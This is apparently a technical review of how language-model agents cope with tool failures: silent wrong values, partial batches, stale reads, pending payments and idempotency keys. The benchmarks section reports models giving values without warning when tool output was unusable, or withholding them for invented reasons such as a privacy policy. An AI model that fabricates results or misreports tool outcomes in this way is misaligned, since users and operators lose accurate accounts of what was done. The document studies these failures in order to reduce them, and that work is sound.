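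Neither longer reasoning nor an instruction to check results helped. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts that don't. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no more likely to reach the right end state. Kraishan also told models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. For one pair of models, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. He notes that a short disclaimer did improve detection in an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, but there the model was asked to judge a single output and had no task to continue.

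All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the levels may well have changed since. The judging also counts an agent that noticed the fault but kept quiet as having missed it. A more important limitation for the refund problem is that Kraishan's layer changed only the return value and left the environment as a correct call would have left it. In a silent write failure, the tool reports success without having done the work. Agents would probably notice this less often than they noticed the altered values, because a wrong number can contradict something the agent already knows, such as when a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity, while a false "ok" contradicts nothing.

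In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), a model had to look up a value, such as an account balance, that only the tool could supply, but every tool response was unusable. Two of the eight failure types carried the status "error". The other six carried the status "ok", with the value redacted, corrupted, out of date, cut off or missing. The benchmark has 1,024 items, and the main analysis uses the 688 in which the tool's description promised the requested value. A reply counted as dishonest if it either gave a value without warning that it might be unreliable or withheld the value for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy.

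Under a typical operator's prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies to 14.10% of the items. It gave none when the status was "error". When the status was "ok", the rate depended on what replaced the answer: 45.3% for a redaction mark, 23.3% for corrupted text, 8.1% for an empty result and 3.5% for a response that broke off. A placeholder in the right field evidently leads the model to answer more often than a visible gap does. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

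In Wu's assistant, a case from outside the laboratory, a malformed character in scraped text made a request fail, and a script stored the resulting error messages where a later step expected news. The language model that summarised the file then sent the user an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Wu fixed the problem by changing one symbol so that the script's error messages went to a separate output.

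Sethi and colleagues required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer, and listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a named way to report failure, lowered the rate only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. When the model declared FAILED, its reply was honest in at least 99.69% of cases, so ordinary software can read the line and act on it. But every tool response in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have earned a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often the extra line makes a model reject a usable response.

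An empty result such as "no refunds" can be a legitimate answer to a query about an order, and the agent in the refund log acted on it in call 2. It can also mean that the query failed. In Wu's longest incident, which lasted 60 days, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system had denied access to the scheduled programs. The diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access and returned empty output, which made everything look normal. Wu then had those tools record "access denied" as a separate finding. If an agent's tools also distinguished a failed query from an empty result, their output would show the model which had occurred.

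Panthi and Abdelfattah put the check outside the model. Their monitor learns regularities from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive or that a response repeats a value from the request. When a result breaks one of these rules, the monitor passes it on unchanged and attaches a note with the broken rule and a list of other tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the note. On 80 difficult workflows with injected faults, four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with it. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of alternative tools but kept the warning, the gain disappeared.

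The monitors made no measurable difference to task completion where agents could finish despite the fault. In a simulated shop, when the fault was an impossible order status, one model completed 6 of 50 tasks without the monitor and 20 of 50 with it. When the fault was a payment total that did not add up, it completed 35 of 50 either way. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, the count was 25 of 32 with and without the monitor. These counts can include runs with errors, because an agent can pass on a corrupted value and still satisfy the test.

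Detection also depends on whether the rules cover the fault. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on eight further fault types, which were based on Wu's incidents and written by someone who had not seen the monitor's rules. It caught about 46% of these faults. It found 25 of 30 faults that showed up in structured values but only 6 of 27 that lay inside plausible text. The completion rate did not change. A bare "ok" for a refund that never happened would also pass, because it contains no price, date or total for a rule to test.

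False alarms limit the use of such monitors when faults are rare. In an audit on the difficult workflows, the monitor flagged 79.6% of the silent faults and 1.39% of the correct results. At those rates, if one result in a hundred is wrong, only about 37% of the flags would be correct. On fault-free workflows, the agents completed 74 of 114 runs both with and without the monitor, but five runs succeeded only with it and five only without it.

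## Batches that complete in part

Many tools let a caller request several changes at once. Partial completion means that only some of the changes requested in one call occur. Suppose a shop recalls a product and owes ten customers 80 dollars each. The agent requests all ten refunds in one call, but only seven customers receive their money. The log has a single entry for the call, and neither "ok" nor "error" describes the outcome correctly.

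### All-or-nothing, itemised and interrupted batches

An all-or-nothing batch makes either every requested change or none. For example, a transaction in DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database, applies up to 100 writes as a single unit, according to AWS's *Use DynamoDB batch operations and transactions*. A timeout still leaves the caller unsure whether the transaction committed, but the caller can rule out partial completion.

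In an itemised batch, each change succeeds or fails separately, and the response contains results for individual items. DynamoDB's batch write, which takes up to 25 operations, is an example. Each put or delete is atomic, but the batch as a whole is not.

An interrupted batch stops midway, and the caller does not learn where. One of the database tools in Li's simulator inserts rows one at a time and keeps the rows inserted before a failure. In the experiments, a fault stops a four-row batch after two rows, and the agent receives only a timeout. An itemised batch has the same problem whenever its response is lost, because the response contained the result for each item.

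After some errors, the caller knows that no part of the batch was carried out. DynamoDB, for example, rejects an entire batch write if it names a table that does not exist, contains more than 25 operations, or has two operations on the same item.

A single call can also have several effects without looking like a batch. A refund tool might pay the customer through a payment service, mark the order as refunded in the shop's database, and add an entry to the accounts. The shop can put its own two changes into one transaction, but that transaction cannot include a payment made by another company. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues test agents on a similar task, in which recording an invoice means updating a row, creating a matching record and setting the record's status. A fault can leave a record without required fields, and the tool may still return HTTP 200.

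### How interfaces report partial results

HTTP has a status code for mixed results, 207 (Multi-Status). *RFC 4918* (Dusseault, 2007) defines it for WebDAV, an extension of HTTP for managing files on a web server. The response body contains a separate status for each file or property. The recipient has to read the body because a server may send 207 after a success, a partial success or a failure.

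In one of Dusseault's examples, a client asks a server to set a document's authors and remove its copyright owner. WebDAV requires the server to carry out all such instructions or none. The server refuses the removal, so it makes neither change, but it still answers with status 207. In the response body, the removal has status 409 (conflict) and the change to the authors has 424, which means that it failed only because another change did.

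DynamoDB lists failed operations in a field called UnprocessedItems, even when the call as a whole succeeds. AWS's *batch-write-item* recommends resending only those items in a loop, with growing delays, until none are left. If DynamoDB is too busy to process any of the items, it returns an error instead.

Kinesis, an AWS service that collects streams of records, returns one result per record, in request order. The results don't include an identifier from the request, so a caller must match them to its records by position. Kinesis keeps processing later records after one fails. A sample response in AWS's *PutRecords* has the status "200 OK" although two of its three records failed.

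In queue processing, the report goes in the opposite direction. AWS Lambda runs a developer's function on batches of messages from a queue, and the function reports the outcome to Lambda. By default, an error in the function returns the whole batch to the queue, including messages it had already processed. If the developer turns on partial batch responses, the function returns a list of the failed messages. In the example in AWS's *Handling errors for an SQS event source in Lambda*, a function that fails on the second and fourth of five messages returns the identifiers id2 and id4, and only those two messages go back to the queue.

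| Interface | What the report lists | What it means if an item is not listed |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB batch write | operations that failed | the operation succeeded |
| Kinesis PutRecords | every record | does not occur |
| WebDAV deletion of a folder | files and folders that the server could not delete | deleted, unless it is a folder that contains a listed item |
| Lambda partial batch response | messages that failed | processed |

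A list of failures is short, but any failure left off it looks like a success. Lambda treats an empty list, a null list and even a null response as complete success, so a function that catches an error but does not add the message to the list loses the message. But if the list contains an identifier that does not exist, Lambda treats the whole batch as failed.

The results for individual items can also be uncertain. Amazon's Firehose service, which delivers streams of data to storage, returns a failure count, which AWS's *failedPutCount* defines as the number of records that "might have failed". If some of them did arrive, a caller that resends them all creates duplicates.

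### Reading only the top-level status

Apple's software for opening WebDAV folders on a Mac once treated every HTTP status beginning with 2 as a complete success. A developer described the consequences in *webdavfs does not correctly interpret 207 Multistatus response* (2010), published on Open Radar, a site where developers post bug reports they have sent to Apple. He locked a folder on the server and then tried to create a file in it from the Mac. The server returned status 207 with two errors in the body, one for the requested file and one for the locked folder. The Mac reported success, but the file did not exist.

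The same mistake is easy to make with Kinesis, which returns a 200 status even when some records fail. A rule in Amazon's code-checking software, *Check failed records when using kinesis*, warns developers always to check the failure count, because otherwise they may lose records.

A wrapper that passes such a response to a language model cannot mark it as mixed with the Model Context Protocol's error flag, which is either true or false. If seven of ten refunds succeeded and the wrapper sets the flag to false, the agent may email three customers about money they will not get. If the wrapper sets it to true and the agent repeats the call, seven customers may be refunded twice. The result's text therefore has to list the failed orders.

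### How many outcomes fit a timeout

When a batch of n items times out, the number of possible outcomes depends on how the service processes the batch. This count assumes that each item takes effect at most once and that the service has finished processing the batch.

If the service handles a batch of n items in order and stops at the first failure, the number of items done fully describes the outcome. That number can be anything from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 possible outcomes. If the items succeed or fail independently, there are 2ⁿ. For n = 10, there are 11 outcomes in the first case and 1,024 in the second. DynamoDB processes a batch write in parallel, so a full batch of 25 has 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible outcomes.

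A service that processes a list in order but continues after a failure can leave any combination of items done, so processing in order does not by itself reduce the number of possible outcomes.

Partial information rules out more possible outcomes for some kinds of batch than for others. Suppose a wrapper returns "7 of 10 succeeded" but drops the list of which items succeeded. If the batch stops at the first failure, the first seven items must have succeeded. If the items run independently, any three may have failed, and there are 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 ways to choose them.

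| What the caller knows | Outcomes if items run in order and stop | Outcomes if items are independent |
|---|---|---|
| timeout | 11 | 1,024 |
| 7 of 10 succeeded | 1 | 120 |
| which items failed | 1 | 1 |

The count also determines how much checking the caller has to do. If the caller can look up only one order at a time, it needs at most four lookups for the ordered batch, because it can check an order near the middle and halve the remaining range each time. It needs ten for the independent batch, because it can't infer one order's result from the others. If the service can list all refunds at once, the caller doesn't need these separate lookups.

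If any item may have run twice, each independent item has three possible outcomes, and ten items have 59,049 possible combinations. If the service is still working on the batch, late commits can change the outcome after a lookup.

### Three ways to continue

The simplest response to an interrupted batch is to repeat all of it, which is safe only if every item is idempotent. If five of the ten refunds went through, a repeat brings the total to fifteen refunds and 1,200 dollars instead of 800. A DynamoDB put replaces any existing item that has the same key, so a repeat normally leaves the table as it was. But if another program has changed an item in the meantime, the repeat would overwrite the newer version. DynamoDB does not accept conditions such as "only if unchanged" on the individual operations in a batch write.

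Repeating only the missing items avoids this waste, but the caller must be able to identify them from the service's response or through a query. The service must also have stopped working on the original batch, or the caller may repeat an item that is about to take effect. Li counts an interrupted batch among the faults that a careful agent can resolve by reading. Both conditions hold in his simulator, where the batch has ended and the database query immediately shows every committed row.

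Services that process records in a fixed order sometimes keep only a position and restart from there. When a Lambda function reads from a stream and reports several failures, Lambda resumes at the earliest one. If records 3 and 7 of ten failed, Lambda restarts at record 3, so the function also receives records 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 a second time. Powertools for AWS Lambda, a library that produces these reports, lowers the chance of repeated processing but does not guarantee against it, according to its documentation. To avoid repeating records that succeeded, the function has to stop at the first failure, as AWS advises for queues that preserve order.

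The caller can also resend the whole batch under its original idempotency key. This option requires the most from the service, which must record its progress under the key and commit each item together with that record. If it stored the key only when the batch was complete, a retry after an interruption would rerun the items already completed. If it stored the key at the start and answered every retry with "already received", the remaining items would never run. Li's proof that keys are sufficient therefore assumes that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped. In his experiments, duplicates after interrupted batches fell from 25% to 0% once every write accepted such a key.

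If a caller uses one key for a whole batch, a retry with that key should include the whole batch, not just the missing items. A service may reject a key it has already received if the contents differ, and AWS advises reusing a transaction's token only for an identical transaction. Giving each item its own key is more flexible, because the service can skip items it has already processed, even if they arrive in a different batch.

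### Rules about every item and about no item

Suppose the agent may report the recall as settled only after every one of the ten customers has been paid:

G(reported → P refunded(o₁) ∧ … ∧ P refunded(o₁₀)).

A batch of ten refunds times out and the agent sends the report anyway. An ordered batch has 11 possible outcomes and an independent batch has 1,024, but in both cases only the outcome with all ten refunds satisfies the rule. The verdict is undetermined, and these counts don't show how likely a violation is, since a complete batch with a lost answer may well be the most common case. Proof that one order had no refund when the report went out is enough to show a violation, but a checker needs evidence for all ten to show that the rule was satisfied.

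Now take a rule that no order may be refunded without an earlier approval:

G(refunded(o) → P approved(o)).

If a manager approved all ten orders beforehand, the rule is satisfied whichever refunds went through, provided the service makes only the refunds requested. The request sets an upper limit on the effects, so a checker can sometimes settle a "no item" rule without knowing the outcome.

If the manager approved every order except the seventh, the rule is violated in every outcome that includes the seventh refund. These are 4 of the 11 possible outcomes for an ordered batch (seven, eight, nine or ten refunds) and 512 of the 1,024 for an independent one, so the verdict is undetermined for both. The message "7 of 10 succeeded" would establish a violation in the ordered batch, because the seventh refund must have gone through. In the independent batch, the seventh refund could be one of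 the three that failed, so the message would establish a violation only if at least four orders lacked approval.

Rules can also relate two items in the same batch. For example, a batch might copy a customer's record to an archive and later in the list delete the original, under a rule that forbids deletion without an earlier copy. If the service works in order and stops at the first failure, every possible outcome satisfies the rule, even if nobody knows whether either change occurred. If the items are independent, one of the four possible outcomes is a deletion without the copy. If the service works in parallel, even a response that confirms both changes does not show that the rule held, because the deletion may have come first.

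### Existing and complete records

After a partial completion, an agent or a checker often looks for the record that the call should have created. Finding none is good evidence that the call did not complete, subject to any visibility lag. Finding one is much weaker evidence that it did. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore define success by a condition on the contents. For the invoice task, the row must exist, carry the right invoice number and show the right amount:

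C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount],

where S′ is the state after the call and a is the requested action. A query that tests only the first part accepts a row with an empty amount. If each of the two fields may independently be right or wrong, there are four ways for the row to exist, and only one of them is complete. A refund record can similarly exist with an amount of 60 dollars instead of 80, or with the status "failed".

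Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that software cannot infer such a condition from the call alone. Someone who knows the task has to write it, and a verifier that doesn't check every field may accept a partial result as complete.

The condition for the invoice also misses duplicates, because a table with two correct rows satisfies it too. At the highest fault rate, agents that simply retried after errors ended with a correct state in 96% of the invoice runs, although 76% of the runs contained duplicate writes. To detect duplicates, a check has to count the matching records and compare the count with the number requested. For the ten refunds, it has to find exactly one refund of 80 dollars for each order, because a total of ten could also include two refunds for one customer and none for another.

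## Reads that do not yet show a completed write

An agent can ask the service whether a call took effect, but the answer may be out of date. In history B of the refund log, the service had paid out 80 dollars before the agent asked for the list of refunds, but the list came back empty. Many large services can return outdated answers even when every part is working, because they store the same data in several places.

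### Copies that fall behind

Large services keep several copies of their data, called replicas, on different machines so that they keep running if one machine fails. Each change has to travel from one replica to the others.

Suppose the payment service keeps its refunds on two machines. The first machine commits a refund, answers the caller, and only then sends the change to the second, perhaps in batches every few seconds. If the agent's query reaches the second machine before the change does, the list the agent gets back won't include the refund.

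In All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2008), Werner Vogels of Amazon gives a condition that rules this out. Let N be the number of copies, W the number that must confirm a write before the service reports it complete, and R the number that a read consults. If

W + R > N,

then every read consults at least one copy that has the latest completed write, because two groups of W and R copies cannot fit into N copies without overlapping. If both of the payment service's machines had to confirm each refund, W would be 2 and R would be 1, and 3 is greater than 2. In the example only one machine confirms, so W + R equals N and a read can miss the refund.

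The stricter setting makes the service less available. If every copy must confirm every write, one unreachable machine blocks all writes. Vogels argues that networks of this size will sometimes split into parts that cannot reach each other, so designers must choose between refusing some requests and returning some outdated answers.

### Strong, eventual and read-your-writes consistency

Vogels defines the main guarantees by what different processes see after process A has changed a value.

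- Under strong consistency, every read after the update completes returns the new value, whoever makes it.
- Under eventual consistency, all reads will return the new value at some point, provided that nobody changes it again. Until then, some reads may return the old one.
- Under read-your-writes consistency, A itself always sees its own change, but other processes may not.
- Under monotonic reads, a process that has seen the new value never gets the old one afterwards.

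Read-your-writes consistency may not be enough for an agent that checks its own work, because services often provide it by sending all of a client's requests to the same server, or only for the length of a session. An agent that writes through one tool and reads through another may look like two clients. A failure can also end the session, and the guarantee does not carry over to the next one, so the agent could lose it just when a timeout gives it a reason to check.

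These guarantees also apply only to completed updates. AWS's *What is Amazon S3?* says that a read will return newly written data if it starts after the caller has received a successful response to the write. A caller whose write timed out has no such response, so the guarantee does not cover that write. DynamoDB has the same limit. According to AWS's *Consistency Model*, a strongly consistent read reflects all writes that received a successful response before the read.

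### What services document

Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines, follows an eventual consistency model, so a program can create a machine, use its identifier immediately after receiving it and get the error InvalidInstanceID.NotFound. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that this "does not mean the instance does not exist". A bug report at the Apache Software Foundation describes a program that labelled new machines as soon as it created them, which sometimes failed with that error.

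AWS advises callers to repeat the query, waiting a couple of seconds at first and gradually increasing the wait to a few minutes. It also recommends waiting between commands after a query has returned the right answer, which makes sense if the next command may reach a copy that is still behind.

Amazon S3 was eventually consistent until December 2020. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Update*, some reads and listings might not show a file for a short time after S3 had accepted and stored it. All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021) traces most of the problem to the caches that hold information about each file. On rare occasions, a write went through one part of the cache while a read went through another. To detect outdated results, some customers kept their own record of what they had written.

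Amazon's engineers added a component to S3, the "witness", that is notified whenever an object changes. On each read, the cache checks the witness to see whether its information is out of date, and if so, S3 fetches the current version from permanent storage. The engineers could have bypassed the caches, but that would have slowed S3 down. Checking the design, partly by mathematical proof, took more work than building it. Since the change, any read after a successful write has returned the latest version, and listings have reflected all changes, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now delivers strong read-after-write consistency automatically for all applications* (2020).

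S3 stores files in containers called buckets, whose settings are still eventually consistent. A list of buckets may include one the caller has just deleted. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first turning on version history for a bucket before writing to it.

In DynamoDB, the caller chooses how consistent each read is. Reads are eventually consistent by default, and AWS explains that such a read can miss a record just after its write returned status 200. Setting the ConsistentRead parameter to true avoids this. A tool that uses the default can therefore return an empty result after a successful write, and the agent's log does not show which kind of read the tool used.

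### Positive and negative reads

With a visibility lag of λ, a read at time t shows only refunds that committed before t − λ. A list with a matching refund therefore proves that the refund committed before the read, whatever the lag. An empty list proves only that no refund had committed before t − λ, so histories A, B and C all remain possible after call 2. In practice the lag varies from read to read, so any conclusion from an empty list has to assume the longest possible lag.

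Liu and colleagues weight the same three possibilities equally when they score a decision. An unprotected repeat therefore counts as a duplicate in two of the three cases, and leaving the matter open counts as an omission in one. The equal weights are not estimates of how often each case occurs.

A read that finds a matching record shows that the call completed only if the record can be tied to that call. Suppose a colleague had already refunded 80 dollars for the same order by hand. The agent would find a refund with the right order and amount, even though its own request never ran. If the agent sends an identifier with the request and the service stores it in the record, the agent can check that the refund is its own. Comparing lists of refunds from before and after the request is weaker evidence, because visibility lag may have kept an older refund out of the first list.

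If reads are not monotonic, a refund can appear in one list and be missing from the next. Unless the service can delete refund records, an agent should treat one matching record as stronger evidence than any number of later empty lists.

A deleted bucket may still appear in a list, so its presence there does not show that the deletion failed. Nor is absence safe evidence of deletion. If a program tries to shut down an EC2 machine and gets the NotFound error, the machine may still be running, because the error may mean only that the record of its creation has not yet reached every copy of the data.

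### When an empty answer is conclusive

A caller can eventually rely on an empty answer if it knows both the lag λ and the longest processing delay Δ, counted from the time s when it sent the request. The request commits by s + Δ or not at all, and any commit is visible after s + Δ + λ. An empty answer to a read made after that time proves that the request has not taken effect and never will.

In Li's simulator, some requests commit 90 seconds after the agent sends them, and a sent email takes 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder. A search of the folder is therefore not conclusive until 90 + 120 = 210 seconds after the request.

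Li's simulated services have different lags, and for two of them the waiting time also depends on which tool or platform the agent chooses for the query. If the longest processing delay is 90 seconds, the waiting times are as follows.

| What the agent queries | Visibility lag | Conclusive after |
|---|---|---|
| list of recent tickets | none | 90 s |
| text search over tickets | 120 s | 210 s |
| Sent folder | 120 s | 210 s |
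| posts on Weibo, a social platform | 180 s | 270 s |
| posts on X | the simulator has no query | never |

An agent can get this wrong if it measures its wait from the error. Suppose sending an email times out after 30 seconds, and the agent reads in the documentation that the Sent folder can lag by two minutes.

| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | the agent sends the request |
| 30 | the time limit expires, and the agent starts a 120-second wait |
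| 90 | the mail service sends the email |
| 150 | the agent searches the Sent folder, which shows only emails sent before second 30 |
| 210 | the email appears in the folder |

At second 150 the agent finds nothing and sends the email again. The same thing happens with any time limit, because a read λ after the timeout shows only effects that committed before the timeout, and a late commit by definition comes after it. So waiting for the documented lag protects against a lost acknowledgement but not against a late commit. Li's proof starts from the timeout but adds both delays, so with these figures the agent would read at second 240, which is safe but 30 seconds later than necessary.

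Agents made this mistake in Li's experiments. In runs with a late commit, all 123 agents that waited at least 60 seconds and then repeated the write produced a duplicate, and nearly all of them had started counting the documented lag at the error. The rate is 100% partly because of how Li chose the group. The original request always commits in these runs, so any repeat without a key creates a duplicate. An agent that waited long enough would have found the original and had no reason to repeat the write.

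Li also isolates the effect of the lag, using cases where the write committed immediately and only the response was lost. Agents that checked before repeating the write produced duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the read was eventually consistent and in 0.8% when it was strongly consistent.

The formula needs maximum values, but published figures are often typical ones. AWS says DynamoDB's copies "usually" agree within a second. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that new entries in a memory shared by several agents took a median of about 0.8 seconds to appear in search, but a median sets no upper limit. Writing all the entries first and then working through a queue of searches gave misleading results, because the recorded delay grew with the number of searches. The reliable method was to write one entry at a time and search for it continuously from the moment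 the write finished.

Vogels notes that, if no failures occur, designers can work out the longest lag from communication delays, load and the number of copies. A timeout is often a sign of overload or failure, so a lag estimated under normal conditions may be too short for a caller checking after a timeout.

If the limits and clock times were known, some of the refund log's possible histories could be ruled out. If call 2 had come more than Δ + λ after call 1, the empty list would rule out histories B and C, leaving only A, with a single refund. Because the log has no clock times, the empty list doesn't rule out any of the histories.

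### Outcomes that do not exist yet

A read can be current and correct without showing how a call will end. When a shop takes a card payment, it asks its payment processor to capture the money, which means collecting an amount that the customer's bank has approved. The capture later either settles, meaning the shop gets the money, or fails. Until then, a query can return only "submitted".

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tests decisions in this situation. Each of its 321 simulated tasks concerns one order with a pending payment capture. A hidden log holds the true events, and four systems receive messages about them: the processor's status database, the shop's ledger, its order management software and the bank statement. For each system separately, the simulator can delay, lose, repeat or reorder messages, apply them only in part, or serve old data. The agent may read the four systems, wait,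 retry the capture, ship the goods, refund the customer or hand the case to a human. It can also query the hidden log directly, but that query returns "unknown" until the capture has settled or failed.

In one case, the shop submits a capture at second 10 and it settles at second 300. The agent takes over at second 120 and must ship by second 600. The settlement messages to the processor's database and the order software get lost, so both keep showing the order as unpaid indefinitely. The bank statement shows the money at second 360, 60 seconds after settlement, when the bank posts its next batch. An agent that trusts the processor's database and submits a new capture charges the customer twice. The direct query returns "settled" from second 300, which leaves enough time to ship.

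Sharma relies mainly on 45 pairs of twin tasks. At the moment of decision, the four systems look the same in both twins except for the order names, and the direct query returns "unknown" for both. Afterwards, one capture settles and the other fails permanently. Sharma checked that the twins matched under all five random seeds used in the evaluation. At first only one pair passed, and it took several corrections to make the rest match because the simulator had given the twins different random faults.

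The check covers a single moment. Li's definition of indistinguishable outcomes requires every read to agree until the effect becomes visible, but Sharma did not prove that twins stay alike while an agent waits, reads again or retries with a key. Although the twins eventually need opposite actions, the best step at the moment of decision may be to wait in both cases.

The wording of a rule affects what a checker can conclude about the twins. Suppose the agent ships while the direct query still returns "unknown". The rule G(shipped → P settled), "ship only after settlement", is violated in both twins, because the query reliably shows that no settlement has happened. The rule G(shipped → F settled), "every shipped order is eventually settled", will be satisfied in one twin and violated in the other, so a checker cannot decide it from a log that stops at that point.

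Sharma ran nine fixed procedures on every task under all five seeds, 14,445 runs in total. One of the procedures, the reference, had advance information about how and when each capture would end. The losses below are averages per order, measured against the reference.

| Procedure | Tasks right | Right under all five seeds | Loss if the capture settles | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship once the ledger shows a submitted capture | 65.7% | 32.7% | $113.07 | $393.99 |
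| alternate between reading the systems and deciding | 54.0% | 17.4% | $222.66 | $11.28 |
| ship or refund only after the direct query returns an outcome | 85.4% | 85.4% | $199.42 | $8.40 |

The two loss columns cover only the twins. Shipping early had the second-highest share of correct tasks among the procedures without advance knowledge, because most captures in the collection settle. But averaged over both twins, it lost $253.53 per order, more than any other procedure. The cautious procedure, which waits for an outcome, lost an average of $245.16 per order when the outcome came after the shipping deadline.

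Sharma also tested three Google language models on 86 runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 93.0% right, the same share as the cautious procedure on those runs, but it lost $13.99 per order while the procedure lost $6.30. The models used the direct query in 99.6% of runs and took an irreversible step before the outcome existed in 0.4%. Their instructions stated that a submitted capture has no outcome until the processor produces one, but did not tell them to wait or which query to use.

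Sharma tested only three models, all from one company, and chose the delays and costs without measuring a real processor. The best procedure ignores the four conflicting systems and relies only on the direct query, so its score shows how valuable such a query is. Sharma did not test how well an agent could do without one.

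## How a caller can settle an uncertain outcome

After a timeout, a caller can retry in a way that won't repeat the effect, find out what the original request did, or leave the outcome unresolved. The choice depends mostly on what the service offers, but also on what the caller did before the first attempt. In the refund log, the agent sent call 1 without an idempotency key, and adding a key later would not let the service match a retry to that call.

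### Requests that are safe to repeat

Most tool calls made over a network use HTTP, a protocol in which each request has a method. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) classifies PUT, which replaces a record, and DELETE as idempotent, along with the methods that only read. POST is not idempotent, and services generally use it to create something new, such as a refund.

If the connection breaks before the response arrives, a client can repeat a PUT. It should not automatically repeat a POST unless it knows that the request is idempotent or can detect that the server never applied the original. Repeating an idempotent request has the same intended effect as sending it once, but the response may differ, so an agent that repeats a successful deletion may get "not found" and should not treat that as a failure.

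### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key makes a POST safe to repeat. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and its guide to errors describe how to use one with version 1 of its payment API. For the 80-dollar refund, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The caller creates a key before the first attempt, either a random string or one derived from something like an order number. It stores the key, so that it can still find it after a crash.
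2. The caller sends the key along with the request.
3. The service checks the request and starts to execute it. It then saves the status code and body of its response under the key, even if the response is an error. If it rejects the request before starting, for example because a parameter is invalid, it saves nothing.
4. If the same key arrives again with the same parameters, the service returns the saved response without executing anything. A header marks the response as a replay.
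5. If the original is still running, the repeat gets status 409 (conflict). The caller should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund.
6. If the key arrives with different parameters, say 60 dollars instead of 80, the service returns an error.
7. The service may delete the key once it is 24 hours old. A request that uses the key after that runs as a new one.

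Suppose calls 1 and 3 in the refund log had carried the same key. In history A, call 1 never ran, so call 3 makes the refund. In history B, the refund had already committed, so call 3 returns the saved answer. In history C, call 1 is still in flight. If the service is executing it, call 3 gets a conflict and the agent tries again later. If call 1 has not yet reached the service, call 3 makes the refund, and call 1 gets the saved answer when it arrives. The customer receives 80 dollars in every history, so the agent doesn't need to find out which one happened.

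This works only if both calls carry the same key, so the key must come from a program that tracks which calls belong to the same refund. Stripe's software libraries can generate keys for their own retries, but an agent that calls its refund tool a second time normally starts a separate library call, which gets a new key. Stripe therefore tells developers whose programs retry across separate calls to store one key per operation and pass it to every attempt.

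Software can also compute the key from the request. In *UndoBench*, a test of how agents recover from faults, the software derives each key from the task, the tool's name and the arguments. A repeated request then gets the same key even after a restart, but so does a second refund that the shop owes. If the customer had returned two items at 80 dollars each, the service would respond "ok" to the second request and pay nothing. Deriving the key from the returned item's number would avoid this.

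### Why one key gives one effect

Li proves that repeating a call with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces exactly one effect, provided that the service executes each key at most once, repeats receive the original outcome, and a batch that stops midway under a key resumes where it stopped.

Let n be the number of times the effect occurs.

- Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a delayed original and any duplicate that the network creates. The service executes a key at most once, so n ≤ 1.
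- The caller stops only when it has an acknowledgement, and the service acknowledges a key only after executing it, so n ≥ 1.

Therefore n = 1. The argument doesn't rely on reads or time limits, so it holds even when requests may commit arbitrarily late, a case in which checking alone cannot rule out duplicates.

Real services only partly meet these conditions. The upper bound requires a service to store the key for as long as any copy of the request may still arrive. If a service deletes keys after 24 hours, a copy that spends 25 hours in a queue can run the request a second time. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes for that billing service, so an agent that waits an hour for a manager's approval before repeating a request is no longer protected against running it twice.

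The lower bound holds only if an acknowledgement means that the effect occurred. When a caller retries with the same idempotency key, version 1 of Stripe's API returns the saved response, even if it was a 500 error. If the first attempt at a refund failed before any money moved, retrying with that key will therefore never issue the refund. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, a retry in the newer version runs failed or partly failed work again.

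| Service | How long a key protects | What a repeat does if the first attempt ended in a server error |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, version 1 | 24 hours | returns the saved error |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days | executes the failed work again |
| Ratepay | 24 hours | executes the call again |

The payment company Ratepay also runs a keyed call again after a server error. This helps a caller whose refund failed, but it is safe only if the service has a record of how far the failed attempt got. A wrapper's author therefore needs to know how a service handles a keyed call after an error, as well as whether it "supports idempotency keys".

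### Keys that only some services honour

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how much depends on the service's side. Their agents carried out 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Each run had a twin with the same random seed, one without a fault and one in which a change committed but its acknowledgement got lost. The recovery rate counts only pairs in which the agent completed the fault-free run, so it doesn't penalise a model for tasks it could not do anyway. These are the pooled results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2:

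| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| the software repeats the call after any error | 21.48% |
| calls carry keys, but only some services check them | 33.20% |
| calls carry keys, and every service checks them | 97.24% |

With keys checked everywhere, no run contained a duplicate. In the middle condition, only three of the 12 workflows used a service that checked keys. Three others were protected from duplicates in other ways, such as by a database that refuses to make the same change twice. Services in the remaining six ignored the key, so sending one gave no extra protection. Under the best condition, 21 of 762 runs still failed, including 17 in which the model returned an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool.

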